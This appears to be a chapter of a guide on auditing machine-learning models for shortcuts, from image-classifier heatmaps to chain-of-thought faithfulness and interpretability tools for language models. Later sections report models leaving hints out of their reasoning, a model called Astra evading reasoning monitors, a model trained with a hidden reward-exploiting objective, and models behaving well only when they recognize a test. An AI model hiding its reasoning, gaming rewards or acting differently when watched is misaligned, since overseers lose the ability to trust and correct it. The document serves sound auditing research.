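*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining a model may produce an equally accurate copy that uses different inputs, so a ranking that describes each copy correctly can change. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by grouping such inputs and testing them together, as Lighthouse Reports did with the inputs about Dutch.

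### The husky in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new pictures, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

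The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that hides different parts of an input and fits a weighted sum to the changes in the output.

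| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the pictures a second time, since no comparison group looked again without explanations. The test was also fairly easy, because the students could see the snow in the pictures and the two mistakes were clues to it.

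Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an auditor's problem. A classifier sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94.0% of the time on the ordinary test but 57.3% of the time on web pages about the same subjects, partly because it used authors' names and other details from the message headers. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Non-experts recruited online saw explanations of both versions and were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages, whereas the ordinary test would have led them to choose the other. A highlighted name is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of a picture.

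### Searching a thousand categories

Spectral Relevance Analysis searches a category by sorting heatmaps into groups. A newer method instead examines the numbers the network uses to calculate its final scores. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The last layer of their network adds up contributions from 2,048 units to get the score for "hummingbird". The researchers listed these contributions for every training picture in the category and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that vary most across pictures. They call these combinations neural principal components.

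Suppose there are only two units, one for the bird and one for a bird feeder. In half the pictures they contribute 5 and 0 to the score, and in the other half they contribute 5 and 4. Their average contributions are 5 and 2. Only the feeder unit varies, so it forms the main component. This component adds 2 to the average score of 7 when there is a feeder and subtracts 2 when there isn't. In the real data, a feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird pictures.

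The search works as follows:

1. For each of the 128 components that vary most, start with a plain gray picture and let the computer change it to increase that component.
2. Keep the ten generated pictures that the network most confidently assigns to the category.
3. Show a person each of these pictures, the five training pictures in which the component is strongest, and their heatmaps.
4. Mark the component as a shortcut if they consistently show something other than the category's object.

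The first step needs a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because pictures generated with an ordinary network would look like noise.

One person spent about 45 seconds checking each category, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 shortcuts remained in 233 categories, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas. An earlier search by other researchers used looser criteria and found 630 shortcuts in 357 categories, but it missed the bird feeder.

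This method depends on differences within a category. If every hummingbird picture had the same feeder, the feeder's contribution would be part of the average and might not appear in any component.

### When a cue is harmful

Like Lynch and colleagues, Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful if it is enough to make the model name an object that is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the model answers "hummingbird" when there is only a feeder.

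An ordinary test won't reveal that a model relies on feeders to recognize hummingbirds if every test picture with a feeder also shows a hummingbird. Other cues appear in two categories and cause visible errors. For example, jets of water are common in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more common in those of fireboats, so models label many fountains as fireboats.

To test for harmful cues, the researchers built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. They used AUC to measure how well a model separates these photographs from real pictures of the category, such as pictures of feeders from pictures of hummingbirds. A model that ignored the cues should score close to 1.

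The network they used for the search averaged 0.630. A stronger design, ConvNeXt-L, averaged 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 categories and 0.910 when first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000. The larger version has separate categories for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, which probably explains much of the gain. The researchers also raised the first network's average to 0.763, without retraining it, by removing the positive contributions of the shortcut components.

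The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen models got wrong, so the collection is harder than a random set of feeder pictures. These scores therefore don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

The criterion also misses cues that are necessary but not sufficient for recognizing an object. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a classifier that failed to recognize a cow on a beach because there was no grass. The same classifier might never mistake an empty meadow for a cow, so an auditor also has to test the model on the object without the cue.

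### Naming shortcuts from a model's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, developed a method called BEE that produces a list of words instead of pictures. It relies on a model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. BEE works as follows:

1. Give each category a set of weights equal to CLIP's list for the category's name, such as "fire truck".
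2. Train these weights on the labeled pictures. They move away from the name toward whatever helps to identify the category.
3. Have another model write captions for the training pictures, and collect phrases from them.
4. Remove phrases that describe the categories themselves.
5. Compare the remaining phrases with the trained weights, and keep those with the highest scores for each category.

The score of a phrase c for a category k is

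wₖ·c − the lowest value of wⱼ·c for any category j,

where w is a category's trained weights and the dot is the usual product of two lists. For instance, if "fireman" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and 0.05 to the least similar category, it scores 0.25. If "sunny day" has similarities of 0.28 and 0.22, it scores only 0.06, because it resembles every category about equally.

The researchers applied BEE to ImageNet and tested some of the phrases on a version of CLIP trained for ImageNet. For these tests, they generated 1,000 pictures of each kind and checked that the pictures showed what was intended.

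| Animal | Added to the picture | Animal recognized before | Animal recognized after | Wrong answer caused by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | "Fire truck", 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | "American lobster", 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | "Crossword", 36.6% |

The last column is the best evidence of a shortcut, since all three wrong answers had a rate of zero before. The fall in correct answers is harder to interpret, because firemen may stand in front of a peafowl or make it smaller in the picture. Even so, the model labeled a picture without a fire truck as "fire truck" more than nine times out of ten.

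The same pictures reduced the accuracy of other ImageNet models. With firemen present, ResNet-50, a common network, recognized 30.1% of the peafowl, and Swin-B, a newer design, recognized 81.5%. The researchers conclude that these shortcuts come mainly from ImageNet's pictures and not from CLIP.

BEE doesn't need training pictures that break the pattern. To test this, the researchers removed every picture of a landbird on water or a waterbird on land from the Waterbirds training set. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.2% to 57.9% when they discouraged the model from using the phrases BEE had found.

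The method also works on text. In notes about chest X-rays, it linked the phrase "chest examination" with the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of patients with disease that the model caught by 2.2%.

But BEE can only find cues that the captions mention. A caption might mention a fireman, but probably not a small copyright tag or the padding at the edge of a picture. An auditor who has checked BEE's list for an image model still needs to look at heatmaps.

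### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A heatmap can look convincing and still reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that shows what the network learned should change greatly as the weights are replaced.

| Method | Map after the weights became random |
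|---|---|
| Gradient and Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by the input | Kept the object's outline, but lost the pattern of positive and negative values |
| Guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM | Did not change |

The outline is still visible in the second row because these methods multiply the slope by the input, so the picture appears in the map. Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

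The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Even so, some of the heatmaps highlighted sensible-looking parts of the objects.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the test's results depend on the pictures used. When a picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that one and passed the test. Pictures with one central object make the test harder to interpret, because even a useless map tends to show that object.

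An auditor can run the randomization test on her own model and pictures. If the map hardly changes, she should not use it as evidence about that model. A map that does change depends on the weights, but it may still not identify the right cue. So a neat outline of an airplane is weak evidence that a classifier ignores the sky.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the case where an auditor has no list of suspected cues. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures, and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one category in each dataset. To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other categories. A model counted as relying on it if its answer changed to the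 shortcut's category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then compared each model's heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. On their scale, identical images score 1 and two unrelated photographs score close to 0. These are the results for the simple gradient on pictures with a tag.

| Model | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
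| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it, and for dogs they highlighted it slightly more. On pictures without the tag, the maps of the two models differed, but an auditor who has only one model could not make that comparison. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

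The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only half the groups knew about the possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
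| TCAV, which tests a concept that someone has named | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew about the shortcuts and had TCAV rejected the bad models. In the husky experiment, by contrast, the students had seen the classifier's mistakes and could compare pictures with and without snow.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues themselves found that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut if the auditor already suspects it, tests pictures that contain it and makes the heatmaps for the category linked to it.

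An auditor should choose varied pictures for her heatmaps, including ones the model got wrong and some from every source of data. If a heatmap highlights something unusual, such as a tag, she has a cue to test. She can't conclude that there is no shortcut just because the heatmaps show nothing unusual.

### A limit that better software cannot remove

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attribution methods can't be used to answer certain questions about a model, however accurately the software calculates the attributions. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve.

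Completeness is enough to show the problem. Suppose three lenders' models use only income, measured from 0 to 1 with a baseline of 0, and an applicant has an income of 0.5.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

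The attribution is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for all three models. But a small raise would make no difference to the applicant under model A, help her under model B and hurt her under model C.

The theorem extends this to models with any number of inputs. It makes two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about.
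- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the example and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to an input. Her sensitivity is the share of cases in which she detects a response that exists, and her specificity is the share in which she correctly finds none. Taking the worst case over all the possible models, the theorem states that

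specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would have 50% for both, which is exactly on this limit.

A model trained on real data may behave better than the worst case, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether each method could tell if the output was sensitive to an input, and whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, so they are weaker evidence about large regions such as the sky.

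Attributions are still useful despite the theorem. All these methods give the right answer for a simple weighted sum, and the gradient is reliable for very small input changes in any model that has a slope at that point. An auditor can also use a high SHAP value to decide what to test first. But she can't report that a model ignores an input just because its SHAP value is zero, or advise an applicant to raise an input just because its SHAP value is positive.

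For those questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and watching the output. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the auditor tries n random values within a distance δ, her chance of detecting an effect of at least ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give about a 92% chance. For ten pixels that may matter only in combination, such as those of a watermark, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed for a chance above 90%. The number of queries grows so quickly that an auditor still needs some way to narrow the search. A developer may also be able to shape a model's explanations so that they look harmless to an auditor.

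### Shortcuts from models trained without labels

The searches so far looked for cues linked to a category, but many models learn from unlabeled data. They may learn, for example, which pictures resemble each other or what a normal product on an assembly line looks like. Using methods based on relevance propagation, Kauffmann and colleagues report in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) that shortcuts are widespread in such models too.

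*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already studied models that flag unusual inputs and found that every one of them sometimes flagged the right picture because of the wrong part of it. Combining several models reduced the problem because they made different mistakes.

A shortcut in a pretrained model can spread because developers build many products on the same model. Suppose a company trains a model on unlabeled X-rays, and the model learns to treat two scans as similar when they have the same style of lettering. One hospital then adds a final layer that detects pneumonia, and another adds one that detects fractures. Both final layers receive a description of each scan that emphasizes the lettering, even if neither hospital's own data contains a misleading link between lettering and diagnosis. If the original model also discarded details of the lungs or bones, retraining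 the final layer can't recover them.

An auditor of either product should therefore ask which model it was built on and examine that model too. One way is to change only the lettering on a scan and measure how much the model's description of the scan changes, which requires no labels. If the description changes a lot, every product built on the model needs its own test for reliance on the lettering.

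## Checking what a language model relies on

A language model takes text as input and continues it one token at a time. Many models now write out a line of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is also output, and it may be incomplete even when it reads like a full account of how the model reached its answer. An auditor therefore has to test whether it mentions the information that changed the answer.

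### Cues in text

| Cue | Example | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | A question mentions the answer that a professor prefers | Ask with and without the remark |
| A name | An applicant's name suggests her sex or ethnic origin | Swap the name, along with everything else that suggests the same thing |
| A remembered answer | A well-known puzzle was in the training data | Change a number so that the remembered answer is wrong |
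| A fact inferred about the user | A user's wording suggests his politics | Reword the message, or look for the inferred fact in the model's internal activity |

The name test can easily leave other signs of the applicant's sex in place. If an auditor changes "Maria" to "Martin" but keeps "she" or the name of a women's college, the model can still infer that the applicant is a woman. Rewording a message can change too much, because the new version may also be more polite or easier to understand.

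Language models also usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model recommends an applicant for interview in 62 of 100 runs with one name and 54 of 100 with another. That eight-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the same gap over 1,000 runs with each name almost certainly wouldn't be.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

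In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

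Those two models are now old. In March 2026, Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. It works as follows:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as having influenced the model if the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

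The first three steps measure reliance on the hint and work even if the model writes no reasoning. The fourth step tests how well the model's written reasoning works as an explanation.

Young judged the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the program found none.

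| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
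| Someone got it through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers.

The choice of judge matters most for the professor cue. In its reasoning, a model can mention the professor in passing and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the cue, but Claude may not. An auditor should therefore decide what counts as acknowledgment before running such a test.

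The rates, as judged by Claude, also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. The two figures don't show that reasoning has become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model itself may have changed.

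The hint may not have caused all of the changed answers, since small changes in wording can also change an answer. This matters most for the weakest hints. Claude found an acknowledgment in about 231 of the 650 cases in the table's first row. If 150 of the 650 answers had changed by chance, and the reasoning had rightly left out the hint in those cases, the true acknowledgment rate would be 231 out of 500, or about 46%. An auditor can estimate how many answers change by chance by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint and counting how often the answer changes to the same target.

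People who see only a model's final answer learn much less. Telltale phrases appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, whereas a shortcut usually gives the right answer in training. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, using 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, their reasoning may be least informative about the cues that usually lead to the right answer.

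### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of a network's calculations, so it may omit the hint and still describe other steps correctly. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers let models generate more text, the rate of mentioning the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

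They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning. For example, a hint that the answer is B might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B, which then helps produce the answer. But someone who reads the argument won't learn that the hint prompted it, which is what an auditor needs to know.

In another kind of test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part of the reasoning. Young cites work by Lanham and colleagues on Claude models in which the results varied greatly by task, so a good result on arithmetic would not show that a model's reasoning about job applicants is faithful.

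Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They want anyone who uses this reasoning as evidence of how a model works to test its faithfulness and publish the results. They don't want developers to stop using it, because it still helps people communicate with models and monitor them.

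### GPT-6 Astra

Even incomplete written reasoning can help people catch a model's misbehavior. *Monitorability* is OpenAI's term for how much a model's reasoning reveals about its misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's more detailed system card, which describes the decrease as "substantial".

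*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes how OpenAI tested Astra both normally and under instructions to evade monitoring. Most of the evidence that Astra can escape notice comes from the tests with those instructions. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. These tests concern misbehavior, so they don't measure how often Astra's reasoning omits an ordinary cue, such as an applicant's name. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

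Future model designs could make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of a looped Transformer, which runs its internal activity through some of the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more work without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

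### Information that is present and information that is used

With white-box access, an auditor can look for a cue in the model's internal activity. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier like the one Casper and colleagues suggest for predicting a user's politics from that activity. To build one, she could:

1. Collect messages from conservatives and liberals on the same subjects.
2. Run the model on each message and record the activity at one layer, which is a list of numbers, x.
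3. Train a weighted sum, w·x + b, to be positive for one group and negative for the other.
4. Test it on messages from people who weren't in the training data.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the probe itself can rely on superficial cues. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for harmful help. Their harmful and harmless examples came from collections with different formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, so they had to remove these differences first.

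Activation patching tests whether the model uses part of its activity. The auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the cue, then copies one part of the activity from one run into the other and measures the change in the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate this with "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for different verbs. They measure the output by

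m = ln(probability of "are") − ln(probability of "is").

Suppose that after "The teacher", a model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02. Then m, the natural log of the probability of "are" divided by that of "is", is −2.30. The auditor replaces one unit's activity with its value from "The teachers". The probabilities become 0.10 and 0.05, and m rises to −0.69. The unit's effect is the difference, 1.61, so the model relied on it to choose the verb.

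As with covering part of a picture, a result of zero is harder to interpret, because another unit may carry the same information. Patching every unit in turn takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effects by multiplying the slope of m with respect to each unit's activity by the change in that activity. This requires only two forward passes and one backward pass for all units. Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too low. Averaging the slope over ten steps, as in integrated gradients, improved the estimates.

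### Splitting activity into features

Patching can show that a unit matters without showing what information it carries, because most units respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to split the activity into features that each have one meaning. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activity x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error.

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error while penalizing the total of the f values, so that only a few features are active at once.

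For example, suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or 5 of the third direction alone. Both reproduce the activity exactly, but the penalty favors the single feature because its total is lower.

People then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds to "she", "her" and "actress" might get the name "female". The name is a guess, and an active feature shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model relies on the feature, the auditor has to set it to zero or patch it.

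An attribution graph combines these tools to trace a route from the input to the output:

1. Split the activity in each part of the network into features.
2. Estimate each feature's effect on the output, and keep those with large effects.
3. Estimate how much the remaining features affect one another, and draw a line for each large effect.
4. Name the features and read the graph.
5. Switch off features to check the graph against the model.

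Marks and colleagues call their graphs sparse feature circuits. They made one for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". The graph suggests that some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, while others detect the interrupting clause and carry that information past the clause.

A graph small enough to read may leave out most of what the model does. To measure this, the researchers fixed everything outside the graph at its average value and calculated how much of the model's performance remained. In general, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 ordinary units to account for half. But the graph for the athlete sentence, with 86 features and error terms, accounted for only 21% of the performance.

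| Method | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Probe | Information about the cue is present |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature is active, and its name suggests what information is present |
| Activation patching | The output depends on that part of the activity |
| Attribution graph | A possible route from the cue to the output, with estimated effects that the auditor still has to check |
| Editing the text | The output depends on whatever the edit changed |

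### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these tools to repair a classifier that labeled short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse, and that relied on gender to do so. They built it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and deliberately trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession matched in every example. Group DRO and last-layer retraining need at least a few examples that break this pattern, and the training data had none.

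The repair worked as follows:

1. The researchers made a graph of the features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. It contained 67 features.
2. A person examined the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
3. The researchers set those 55 features to zero.
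4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The third column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on this measure.

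| Version | Profession right | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on all four groups equally | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier's 61.9% accuracy is an average over two groups with very different results. Its accuracy was about 99% on male professors and female nurses, but about 25% on female professors and male nurses. These figures come from solving two equations, (a + b)/2 = 61.9% and (a + 1 − b)/2 = 87.4%, where a is the accuracy on the first group and b the accuracy on the second. After the features were removed, the same calculation gives about 93% and 85%.

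Retraining on the original biographies did not make the classifier rely on gender again, presumably because it could no longer use most of the features that carried information about gender. Removing ordinary units worked much less well. Even when the researchers used the balanced test data to choose the 55 units most responsible for predicting gender, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well on this task. The task was therefore easier than it had seemed, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He also doubts that the experiment shows interpretability is useful for discovering a shortcut. He is still impressed that someone who knows about a shortcut can remove it without any labeled data that separates it from the right answer. A better test would use a shortcut that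 can't be removed by deleting a short list of words, such as a user's politics inferred from style.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The researchers in the profession experiment knew what they had planted, but Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) arranged a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned would earn high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. These scores can have systematic flaws. The researchers gave the language model documents describing invented flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited flaws from the documents that it hadn't been trained to exploit.

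Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its behavior. The fourth team could only query the model and did not discover the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind mattered, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in this test. He took this mainly as a sign that people can learn more from training data than he had realized, without examining the model's internal activity. An auditor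 who can get either the weights or the data, but not both, might therefore do better to ask for the data.

The training data won't always contain such clear evidence, though. The researchers had trained this model on documents that described the flaws in plain language. If a model learns a bad behavior from millions of small rewards instead, there may be no such passage for an auditor to find.

### Words that a model has not written

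A newer method turns a model's internal activity into a list of words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and calculate how a small change in each number of its activity would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones.
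2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J.
3. For a new text, multiply the layer's activity, h, by J. This estimates what the activity would usually contribute to the final layer.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does when it chooses its next token, and read the highest-scoring ones.

In symbols, the lens gives

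softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts is essential because it identifies what the activity tends to make the model say in general, instead of what it does in one sentence.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a suspicious instruction hidden in search results. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that the lens can read the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the small part of human brain activity that people are conscious of, but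 the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens could help an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular fault. In a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, much like the one in the team test, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The faults in these models were already known, so the important words were easier to recognize than they would be in a real audit. The lens might also show "trick" in a model without such a fault when that model reads about a trick.

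The words alone show that information is available to the model. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers changed or removed the corresponding activity. When they suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the test. Removing those concepts sometimes exposed harmful behavior that the test had missed. In those cases, the model's good behavior had depended on signs that it was being tested, so it was poor evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

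Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also can't show the many calculations outside the J-space, where a model might still use an applicant's name.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Researchers disagree about how much these tools add to simpler ones. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They hoped a classifier using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn shortcuts than an ordinary probe, which uses all the model's activity. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with forms of disguise that hadn't appeared in training.

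The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, so the autoencoder had probably discarded useful information.

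The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it found them useful for noticing shortcuts in its own data, including the differences in formatting. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could do this about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative.

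It is also unclear whether models actually use these features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce much of a model's activity and still split it into the wrong features.

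Marks replies that Google DeepMind's experiment was not a fair test of the autoencoders. The experiment only limited the number of features, and nobody used their meanings to decide which ones to keep, so even perfect features might not make a better classifier. In the profession experiment, by contrast, a person read the features and rejected the irrelevant ones. Marks also doesn't count an ordinary probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify.

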